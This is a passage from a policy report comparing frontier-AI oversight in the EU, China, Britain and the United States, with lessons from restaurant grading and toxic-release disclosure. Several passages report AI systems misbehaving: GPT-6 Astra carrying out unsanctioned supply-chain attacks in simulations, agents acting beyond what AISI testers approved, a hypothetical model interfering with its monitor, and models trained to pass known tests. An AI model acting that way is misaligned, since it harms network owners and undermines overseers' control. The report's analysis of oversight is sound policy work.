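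Reporting to the regulator in confidence has an advantage over publication. A company would probably write much vaguer reports if its competitors could read them, and full publication could spread dangerous knowledge. The AI Office and any outside experts it appoints must protect business secrets.

But outsiders can't use a confidential report to check the company. The Midas Project could notice OpenAI's missing risk tiers only because the documents were public. The European code requires tiers for the same four dangers, so the AI Office may already know whether OpenAI assigned them, but outsiders can't find out unless the office or OpenAI tells them.

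Outsiders also can't check the regulator. If the AI Office never fines anyone, the companies may be complying, its staff may have missed violations, or the Commission may have found violations and decided not to act. Soares reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "a very big price" after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under another law. Europeans couldn't easily tell whether a threat like that had made the Commission more lenient towards an American AI company.

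AI Frontiers argues that full publication, with dangerous details removed, would be ideal, but accepts that the code's summaries are a significant improvement on earlier practice. Other critics worry more about inaction. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained in July that Europe had met the Hugging Face attack with "silence". Before the Commission's powers took effect, researchers and civil-society groups wrote to urge it to use them. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that they wanted this on record before the first decisions.

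Despite the secrecy, whistleblowers who work with AI developers can report to the AI Office through a confidential channel, and companies that build products on the developers' models can use another. But both groups have to trust the AI Office to follow up, since its investigations are confidential too.

The Commission could publish more without revealing what is in the reports. It could list the model reports it has received with their arrival dates, state whether it found each framework adequate, and, once an investigation ends, name the companies it questioned. Northlake could then keep its 500 logs confidential, but its customers would learn whether the AI Office had accepted a trigger of nine in ten.

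## China: approval before public release

In mainland China, a company must get officials' approval before it offers a chatbot to the public, whereas in Europe it can release a model before anyone at the AI Office has read its report. Chinese rules call the procedure "filing", but officials question the model and can reject it. This is the closest existing equivalent to licensing for generative AI, although it covers public services and not the training of models.

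The procedure is based on the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which several ministries issued in July 2023. They cover services that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, only services with "social mobilisation capabilities or public opinion attributes" have to file, which roughly means services that could sway public opinion or bring people together to act. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026) describes the same criterion in China's 2022 rules on the algorithms that recommend news and videos, so it predates ChatGPT. SB 53 uses computing power to decide whom it covers, but China's filing requirement does not. A small company with a popular chatbot therefore has to file, even though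 a company that keeps a very powerful model for its own research does not.

### From self-assessment to filing number

A provider goes through four steps.

1. It assesses its own service against a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. The assessment covers the training data, the model's answers and safety measures such as complaint channels.
2. It applies to the cyberspace office in its own region. Local officials put questions to the model and review the training data and safety processes, as NBC Chicago reported in 2024, citing the Financial Times.
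3. The national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, completes the filing or declines to.
4. The provider launches the service and displays the model's name and filing number where users can see them.

A company that builds an app on somebody else's filed model has an easier route and only registers with the local office.

The standard also requires a provider to reassess its model after any important update made after launch, but the provider can do this in-house. If Northlake filed a chatbot in March and had largely replaced the model by September, it could assess the new model itself.

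### Two thousand questions

The standard has been in force since November 1, 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert state power, and nine concern discrimination. Five are commercial violations, such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

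The provider writes three banks of test questions and draws a random sample from each.

| What the test checks | Smallest bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers contain none of the 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| The model refuses what it should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| The model answers what it should answer | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5% refused |

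In the first test, people must grade one sample of the model's answers and software must grade another, and the model has to score at least 90 percent on both. The third test prevents a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse every sensitive question. Its questions must cover subjects including China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so the model has to give acceptable answers about them.

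The 90 percent requirement is in the main text of the standard, but the sizes of the question banks and the refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for reference", so a company could in theory use another method. However, the standard states that it supports filing and testing, so an applicant would be unwise to prepare fewer questions than the appendix specifies.

A pass mark that allows 100 bad answers in 1,000 looks lax. It applies to the model's raw output, though, and the provider must also screen what users type in. A bigger weakness is that the mark is an average over all 31 risks. Suppose China added a 32nd, help with biological weapons, and gave it the same minimum share as the political topics: 50 questions in the first bank and 20 in the refusal bank. A model that helped with every weapons question and behaved perfectly otherwise would on average score

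$$1-\frac{50}{2000}=97.5\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-\frac{20}{500}=96\%$$

on the first two tests, and would normally pass both. An average makes some sense for insults, where one bad answer in forty does limited harm. Someone who wants to build a weapon needs only the one good answer. A licence meant to prevent catastrophe would need a separate pass mark for each danger.

### 1,245 approvals and an unknown number of refusals

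By October 31, 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 apps had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counted 748 filed services at the end of 2025, 446 of them filed that year. The regulator therefore approved another 497 in the first ten months of 2026.

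Chinese officials completed 133 filings in September and October, roughly three every working day. Reviewing that many services at the pace of METR's work at Anthropic would have taken one person more than sixty years, so the officials must be doing something much simpler. A simpler review is reasonable for most of these services, which are nowhere near the frontier, but frontier models go through the same procedure.

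The regulator's notice gives neither the number of refusals nor the time an application takes. The best evidence on both comes from a 2024 Financial Times interview with an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*. A special team from the regulator did the audit in the company's conference room. The company failed for a reason that "wasn't very clear", so its staff asked their peers what to change, and it passed on the second attempt. The whole process took months.

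Large foreign companies have also waited for approval. Tate (2026) reported in *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* that Apple's AI service won approval in July 2026, with Baidu and Alibaba as its reported partners. Apple had launched the service in the United States in October 2024. Finding Chinese partners may account for much of that gap, so the gap is a poor measure of how long the regulator took.

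Some products reach the public without approval, or break the rules once they have it. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that the first phase of an enforcement campaign dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products. That is over six times the number of services and apps that had filed or registered by the end of October. Even a state with China's powers apparently can't rely on checking products before release.

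### Weapons and loss of control

None of the 31 risks is about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or a model that escapes its developer's control. A few, such as the promotion of terrorism or danger to a person's health, could overlap with these, but the standard does not require anything like Northlake's pathogen exercise. Northlake could file a chatbot that had helped 60 percent of volunteers through that exercise, and the required tests might never reveal this. They would not detect its model's interference with the monitor either, because they examine what a model says to users.

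A Wall Street Journal article excerpted in Slashdot's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule* traces China's rules to a fear that chatbots could lead people to question the Communist Party.

China addressed catastrophic risk later, and mostly in documents that do not determine whether a service may launch. In September 2025 it published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the framework's warning about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons as perhaps the government's most detailed acknowledgment that AI training includes knowledge of such weapons. The framework proposes removing this sensitive material from training data and discusses the loss of human control over advanced systems.

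Other official bodies have moved more slowly. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that a revised Cybersecurity Law mentioned AI without adding legal requirements, and that new guidelines on AI emergencies referred only briefly to frontier risks. It also reported that a major state-affiliated think tank rated loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The same think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. If any of those models had completed filing, the process had not corrected their weak safeguards.

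### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The 2025 standard mainly consolidated existing practice. A technical document from February 2024, which CSET also translated, already called for a keyword library, a bank of test questions and a refusal test. The new standard gives more detail, including on personal information and copyright in training data. CSET doubts how far the authorities can enforce its stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release models rapidly.

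Rules on AI services that imitate human companions took effect in July 2026, and the filings for September and October included one such service. Also in 2026, China's main standards body set up a working group on AI safety, and a state-backed testing institution added frontier risks to its benchmark, according to AI Safety in China. Another report proposed eight standards for AI agents, six of them for the next one to two years. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* notes that the report is mainly about near-term problems such as data leaks, but also covers limits on an agent's autonomy. These developments could become the basis for a better pre-release test, but they don't appear to have changed the 31 risks so far.

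On November 3, Wang Ruomeng of the national planning agency said that China would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law and set safety standards for a model's whole life cycle. China still has no single national law on AI (Caixin, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*, 2026). If "whole life cycle" includes training and internal testing, the law could cover the period before release, which the Interim Measures do not.

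Wang also said developers should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, according to ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026). Companies would get transition periods and sandboxes where they could try out products under looser rules. China, which has the strongest control over releases, now also wants more disclosure, presumably because a test at launch cannot reveal what goes wrong afterwards.

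### Preparing for a known test

The Chinese system changes what companies do. Euronews (2024) reported that the country's most popular chatbots decline questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. No American disclosure law has yet produced such a uniform change in how models behave. The Chinese system also has not prevented companies from building competitive models. ifeng cites research by MIT and Hugging Face in which Chinese open models accounted for 17.1 percent of worldwide downloads over the past year, compared with 15.8 percent for American models. But publishing a model for download abroad is probably not a public service in mainland China, so many of those downloads may be poor evidence of how burdensome filing is. For the same reason, the filing system does little to prevent the misuse of open models in other countries.

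The companies know a lot about the test in advance. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu are among the organisations that drafted the standard. Its training section suggests that developers improve the model using a bank of risky questions, then test it again. Neither that passage nor the one on the assessment bank requires the training questions to be different from the assessment questions. Specialised agencies now help companies pass, according to Woo's December 2025 Wall Street Journal report, *China's AI regulations, which require chatbots to pass a 2,000-question ideological test*.

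Preparing for a test can teach the skill being tested, as when a learner driver practises parking. If the regulator wants chatbots to avoid certain subjects in ordinary conversation, a company that trains its model on thousands of questions about them is doing roughly what the regulator wants. With weapons, however, the model may learn to refuse familiar questions while keeping the knowledge, and an attacker can keep rephrasing until something works. Northlake's model could go from 60 percent to zero on a published pathogen exercise and still be dangerous.

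An authority could make its test harder to prepare for by writing its own questions, keeping them secret and replacing them often. China does some of this, since officials put their own questions to the model and the standard calls for monthly updates to the question banks. But secrecy also left the company in Hangzhou to guess why it had failed. An authority would do better to publish the dangers and the pass mark for each, keep the questions secret, and give a refused company its reasons in confidence. It would then need staff who can invent good tests, which is harder than marking answers against a list.

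### Would courts and a free press help?

Some of the system's faults come from the state that runs it. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that key parts of the Chinese state's idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". In the United States, a court would very probably strike down a licence that depended on a chatbot's political opinions. A company denied one for unclear reasons could demand an explanation and appeal, and journalists could ask how many others the regulator had rejected. The guessing in Hangzhou is therefore weak evidence against licensing in a democracy.

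The narrowness of the test is a more general problem, and courts could make it worse. A refused company has every reason to sue, but people endangered by a wrongly approved model may never learn that they had a case. A judge would also tend to ask whether the regulator had applied its test correctly, and much less often whether it should have tested for something else. Regulators who expect lawsuits have good reason to prefer a published list and a numerical pass mark, which are easy to defend in court but also the easiest for companies to prepare for.

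The press could do more about what a test leaves out. Anyone who reads the Chinese standard can see that its list omits weapons, and in a freer country a newspaper could embarrass the regulator by reporting the omission. But once a regulator did test for weapons, it would have to keep the questions and many of the results confidential, so reporters would struggle to tell a demanding test from an easy one. Any government that adopted the proposals being discussed elsewhere to allow regulators to block models would face the same difficulty.

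## Government testing and the power to block models in Britain and the United States

China's regulator can refuse to approve a chatbot, but the tests it requires don't cover weapons. In Britain, government scientists can learn a great deal about a frontier model but cannot stop its release. The United States also tests models by agreement, and in late 2026 its politicians and AI companies were arguing about whether to go further. They often confused the ability to test models with the power to block them. Officials who test a model well may still be the wrong people to decide whether it is released, and the power to block can do harm if those who hold it test badly.

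### Testing by agreement

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, was founded in 2023 and studied more than 30 frontier systems in roughly its first two years. No act of Parliament requires developers to cooperate with it, so it gets access to an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that writes standards but does not regulate companies. Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 gave it access to their major new models before and after release. Neither body needs permission to test models that anyone can download, such as those from the Chinese developer DeepSeek,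 which CAISI examined in 2025.

The United States briefly had a stronger rule under President Biden, whose 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply, to make developers of the largest models report their safety test results. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. His June 2026 order created a voluntary 30-day window before release in which national security agencies can examine the models that are best at hacking. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the order gives the agencies no authority to approve or block a launch. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that the administration has completed its framework for these reviews.

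### What the British testers found

On December 1, 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised its hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The institute had hardened the network and not planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

In April, the frontier test had been a much smaller, weakly defended network that takes 32 steps to take over. According to AISI, Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 of the 32 steps. Within eight months, the institute's hardest test could no longer distinguish between the best models, and a law that named a particular test would have become outdated just as quickly.

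Several conditions helped the Astra models. AISI tested them with the safeguards switched off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than the testers intended. AISI has also warned that its test networks generally lack the active defenders and defensive tools of a well-protected company. The result therefore measures what the models can do against a passive target. It is poor evidence of what an ordinary customer could get the released product to do, since that product has OpenAI's safeguards in place.

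The AISI test is still a much better check than most in American law, because officials ran the models themselves. AISI judged that the result supported the "Critical" cyber-risk rating that OpenAI had already given both models. Such a test would be more useful if a developer had rated a dangerous model as safe, but that developer would have the most reason to decline a voluntary test.

AISI also tests what models tend to do without being asked. In September, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models had. Such attacks reach their victims through software the victims rely on. This tendency could matter more to a regulator than a high score on a hacking test, because a user with no bad intentions might trigger it.

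AISI published an incident report after agents behaved in ways its testers had not approved during a comparison of two test networks, which involved 122 runs with seven models. A government laboratory that runs dangerous tests needs containment as good as it would demand from a company. In October, AISI described recent security improvements and listed the work that remained.

Hacking is also the easiest area in which testers can show competence. A model either gets into the network or doesn't, and software can record which. Tests of biological risk don't give such clear results, as Northlake's pathogen exercise showed, and testers assessing loss of control have to guess how a model would behave when nobody is testing it. AISI's success with cyber tests is good evidence that a state can hire capable testers, but it doesn't establish that they can measure every danger equally well.

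### What the company still decides

Northlake could give AISI its finished model four weeks before release, with safeguards removed and full records of the model's reasoning. It could also offer an earlier version for an afternoon, or nothing. Ending cooperation would be legal, and the public might never hear about it.

The company also decides what to do with the findings. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, more than two months before AISI published the December results. AISI may have told the company much earlier, but the decision would still have been OpenAI's.

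Voluntary access has worked better than this makes it sound. AISI's testers don't depend on fees from developers, and a large company has reasons to stay on good terms with a government. Some developers may show more to an adviser than to an authority that could ban their product. One remedy would be to give the testers a legal right to access the model and a duty to report serious findings to a separate body, which would decide whether to block it.

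Britain continues to seek pledges from developers instead. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that developers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed ten principles for responsible development in December, after talks that began with an invitation from King Charles.

### A compulsory test with no pass mark

The strongest bill before the US Senate comes from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories. Anyone who develops, owns or substantially modifies a model above SB 53's computing threshold would have to take part from the start of training, whatever their revenue.

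A developer would have to hand over the model's code, training data and weights on request. The department would run classified tests, with experts attacking the model as skilled criminals might, and send the developer a formal report. A developer that did not take part could not release the model and would owe at least $1 million for each day of the violation, with no maximum set in the bill.

Yet the bill sets no standard that a model must meet, so the government could stop Northlake for refusing the test but not for a poor result. Northlake could hand over everything, receive a report that its model had helped 60 percent of volunteers through the pathogen exercise, and release the model that afternoon. The bill also does not define "take part" or set a deadline for finishing a test, so a hostile official might keep asking for more material and argue that Northlake had not yet complied.

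Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to recommend to Congress a permanent system of federal oversight, including standards and licensing requirements. It would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, possibly including nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

*Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, presents the programme as a source of "real transparency". The public would see little of it, though, because the tests would be classified and the bill does not require the department to publish the reports. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that fears human extinction from AI, welcomes the bill as an institutional foundation that could support stronger controls.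 That reading seems right. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no action after the referral to committee in September 2025, and the bill will lapse in January 2027 unless this Congress passes it.

### Amodei's speed limit

Anthropic's chief executive wants Congress to regulate what happens before release as well. His outline in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. He had already called for evaluators with "employee-like access" and committed Anthropic to accepting them. The new plan would let the government block training that was too risky. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

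The speed limit is the newest part. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The old model could continue the research in the meantime, so the wait would not cost the company that many days. If the new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one, a wait of *w* days sets the company back by

$$w\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right)$$

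days. With a new model that doubles the pace, a 90-day wait costs 45 days. If it adds only 10 percent, the same wait costs about eight. The rule would therefore slow a company most after a large leap, which is when testers most need the time.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version on its own as an experiment, which sets it back a week under the same assumption of a doubling. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the period could grow. The company has also delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026).

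The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds a 14-day wait almost absurdly inadequate. He writes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that six more generations of models might be enough to reach a far more dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days. Six of the proposed legal waits would come to between 360 and 540 days, or half that in lost progress if each model doubled the pace. Each legal wait would at least be long enough for a serious evaluation.

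Enforcement would be difficult. Anthropic promises that during the wait it will not use a new model for research to improve future models' capabilities. But an engineer who asks the model to repair a data-processing program could be doing such research or working on a product. Only someone inside the company could tell which, so enforcing the speed limit probably depends on the embedded evaluators.

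### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", named with Trump's preferred term for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord has four layers: controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*).

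The accord commits the companies to "robust internal controls" and to an "independent external auditor" who assesses whether the controls work. A committee of each company's board would evaluate the reports. The accord also says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

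An auditor working under the accord might well find the nine cases that Northlake's monitor missed, and the board committee could then act on them. But the accord gives the state no role if the committee does nothing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The signatures may matter more in court than the White House intended. California is suing OpenAI partly over public assurances about its safeguards, and a company that signed the accord but never hired an auditor might face a similar claim. The accord's vague wording would help the company's defence.

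| | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Amodei's plan | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In committee since September 2025 | Outline for legislation, November 2026 | Signed by six companies, September 2026 |
| Who examines the developer | Department of Energy | Outside testers and auditors, and evaluators inside the company | Outside auditor who checks internal controls |
| What the government could stop | Release by a company that refuses to take part | Training that is too risky | Nothing |
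| Models not yet released | Developer must take part and hand over material on request | 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next | Company's own controls |

### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says the plan met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Others outside the White House share the suspicion. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raises the possibility that the leading developers want to block new competitors, and Lowe Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that Anthropic needs to keep its place in an effective oligopoly. From the left, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate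 AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

The charge fits some of Anthropic's proposals better than others. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a confidential draft bill that the company was circulating in October. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale defined as catastrophic in SB 53, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, but developers could pay them. The bill would also override some state laws.

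An established developer could easily accept all of that. The word "imminent" might be enough to defeat most attempts to block a model. An attack would be foreseeable given Northlake's 60 percent figure, but Northlake's lawyers would demand evidence that a particular terrorist was about to carry one out.

The November speed limit is harder to explain as self-interest. It would most restrict whichever company had just made the biggest advance, often Anthropic, while rivals with weaker models caught up. A cynic could reply that the proposal places no burden on Anthropic until Congress passes it, and that Anthropic gets credit for asking. Investors didn't seem alarmed. Parekh's newsletter relays a Reuters report that the shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news.

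Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* that Sacks also argues companies need no permission to slow down. He is right, as Anthropic's 14 days show. But the company asks for four to six times as long when its competitors would have to wait too. The gap may reflect how long one developer thinks it can wait alone, or merely how long it is willing to. Either way, the wait is shorter when each company sets its own pace.

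In September, Sacks told CBS News that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" and that developers were responsible for making their technology safe (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He also portrayed the alarm as a political ploy by the major companies (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). These positions are hard to reconcile, because if the companies are manipulating the public for profit, it is strange to rely on their word about safety. The better response to regulatory capture is for the state to appoint the evaluators and write the tests without asking the developers to approve them.

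### Delay

Every week of testing keeps a useful model from its customers, including people who defend networks against attack. If the new model is safer than the one it replaces, testing delays that improvement too. China's approvals can take months, and an understaffed American agency might be no faster.

A deadline for government review would limit the harm from delays. American merger law gives officials an initial 30 days to examine most large deals, and they can extend the period by demanding more information. A similar rule could let a company release a model unless the authority objected in time. The review period would have to start only once testers had working access to the model, or companies would gain by sending awkward material last.

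The safety benefit of blocking a model depends on how soon other developers catch up. In 2025, AISI found that models with downloadable weights were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in its internal cyber evaluations. A later comparison showed a narrower gap, but it did not cover the large advances in hacking that began with Mythos Preview. Blocking one American model may therefore only delay a dangerous capability by months. That delay can still be valuable if software companies use it to repair their products, but a secret block would lose part of this benefit because nobody outside the developer would know that repairs were urgent.

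A check at release would have come too late to stop the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they were still being tested. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill could give officials access before release, but its ban applies only when a developer gives outsiders access to the model. Amodei's plan is the only one of the three that would let the government intervene during training.

### Does the government know enough?

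Trump doubts that outsiders can examine frontier models. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he told reporters after signing the accord, according to Duball. The British tests are fairly direct evidence to the contrary, because a government recruited people who could examine OpenAI's most capable public models and learn something important.

Governments need time to build testing expertise. AISI has existed since 2023, and a setup error still affected its most important cyber result. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to establish a testing programme. The department can handle secrets, which most private auditors cannot, but its knowledge of nuclear weapons would cover only a small part of what the tests require. An office that opened on schedule might at first do little more than collect documents.

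Blocking a model also takes judgement that testers alone can't supply. AISI can establish that a model breaks into an undefended network for $168. Somebody then has to decide how far defenders and safeguards reduce the danger, what the public would lose without the model, and how much risk is acceptable. More engineers would not settle those questions, but Congress could at least decide which dangers justify a block and how strong the evidence must be, and leave the testers to report whether a model met that standard.

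### A licence in political hands

A president with the power to block models could also use it as a threat, and a company might have its application delayed because it criticised the administration or its chatbot gave unwelcome answers about it. Within a week of the accord, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, with the vice president and treasury secretary among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Neither the accord nor the June order gives the force power over releases. If Congress added that power, political appointees close to the president would hold it, and much of their evidence would be secret.

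Broad grounds for blocking a model make abuse easier. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill's list of adverse incidents includes a "significant erosion" of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. These are reasonable subjects for a study, but as grounds for refusing a licence they would let an official find something wrong with almost any successful model. Anthropic's October draft leaves far less room for abuse, but it would let through serious dangers that are not imminent.

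Congress could drop "imminent" and still keep the list of dangers short. It could require written reasons for every block, based on a test that a second team had repeated, and provide for a quick appeal to a court. It could also make each block expire unless a fresh test supported it. A public notice of each block, even without the technical evidence, would make it harder to use a block as a private threat.

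A government can also misuse the power to block models by being too lenient. On the day he signed the accord, Trump promised never to "stifle" the technology. An administration with that outlook might approve a friendly company's model after a superficial test, and the company could then advertise the approval. People may be more reassured by a licence from an unwilling regulator than by a statement that nobody has checked the model.

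### Should federal law override the states?

The White House has proposed a national policy framework that would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would not override state laws, so a developer would face the federal tests as well as the duties imposed by California, New York and Illinois.

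Developers fairly complain about duplicated state duties, and more states may add their own. Some jobs also belong to the federal government. California's Office of Emergency Services could hardly test whether a model helps with nuclear weapons, and a block that applied in only one state would achieve very little.

Publication and compliance audits don't need classified laboratories, and the states have legislated on them. Duball reports that Congress is still deadlocked over AI rules and that House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus "elusive". Overriding state laws first, in the hope of agreeing on federal ones later, would therefore be risky. Congress could instead let developers meet state duties by complying with an equivalent federal law, as Illinois already does.

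If only the accord replaced what the override removed, Northlake could stop publishing its framework, stop sending summaries to California and cancel its Illinois audit. It would still have the obligations that Trump described as morally binding, but no others.

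## What disclosure, audit and certification achieved in other industries

The laws on frontier AI are too new for anyone to measure whether they make the technology safer. Other industries have used disclosure, audit and certification for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results, in one case with a randomised experiment.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county voted to make restaurants display a standard card in the window with the letter grade from their latest health inspection. Inspectors had been scoring kitchens for years, but now customers could see the result before they sat down.

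Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, matched the inspection scores of 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998 with tax records of their revenue. They estimate that the grade cards raised scores by about 5 percent. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score, but afterwards a restaurant earned about 5 percent more with an A than with a B. The old rules had given owners little reason to do better than pass. According to Choices, a magazine on food and farm economics, inspectors could not punish a restaurant that scored above 60, and only a quarter of restaurants had A-grade hygiene before the cards.

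The study's design is fairly strong. The county acted quickly and without warning, inspectors arrived at random times, and cities within the county adopted the rule on different dates, so Jin and Leslie could compare restaurants under different rules in the same months. In cities that had not yet adopted the rule, restaurants received a card but did not have to display it. Hygiene improved nearly as much there, perhaps because owners expected the rule to apply to them soon. Maricopa County in Arizona introduced voluntary grades in 2011, and *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that only 58 percent of inspections there led to a grade posted online.

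Higher scores could also mean that inspectors had become more lenient, so Jin and Leslie checked hospital records. They estimated that the cards had cut admissions for foodborne illness by 20 percent. This famous result has not held up well. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, repeated the analysis with better data and the effect disappeared. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California before the grades were introduced, so illness was likely to fall afterwards anyway. In the working paper version, they found the same apparent effect in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion, but reported that the fall was not statistically significant when they compared Los Angeles with the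 rest of Southern California.

The revenue figures still suggest that diners used the grades. How much cleaner the kitchens became is less certain, since without the hospital data it is harder to rule out that inspectors were lenient. *Fudging the Nudge*, which analyses more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, also found faults in how restaurant grading was designed and carried out.

How information is presented also matters. When the review site Yelp began showing hygiene scores in San Francisco, people's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12 percent compared with the others, according to *Digitizing Disclosure*. A plain warning on the pages of the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9 percent, and restaurants that received one warning became less likely to get another.

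County inspectors produced the Los Angeles restaurant grades that people often cite as a success for disclosure. A restaurant version of SB 53 would instead let each owner write a hygiene plan, inspect their own kitchen and describe the result. Diners also have a stronger reason to act on a C grade than buyers of AI models have to act on catastrophic risk, because diners are protecting themselves.

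Ho and colleagues found that a few outbreaks accounted for most of the food poisoning admissions in the hospital records, so even a good study could easily miss a large effect. Los Angeles had more than 20,000 restaurants and regular cases of food poisoning. AI catastrophes would be far rarer, and there are only a dozen or so frontier developers, so a law could prevent a disaster without anyone being able to show that it had.

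### The Toxics Release Inventory

In 1986, Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register in which American factories report how much of each listed chemical they release. *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States* (Graham and Miller, 2001) states that reported releases fell by 46 percent between 1988 and 1999.

Every factory reports each chemical on the same form each year, so readers can compare factories and follow each one over time. In 1985, Representative Henry Waxman estimated that industry released 80 million pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year, and companies accused him of paranoia. Their own first reports added up to 2.7 billion pounds, more than thirty times his figure. Graham and Miller think these numbers helped Congress pass stricter limits on air pollution in 1990.

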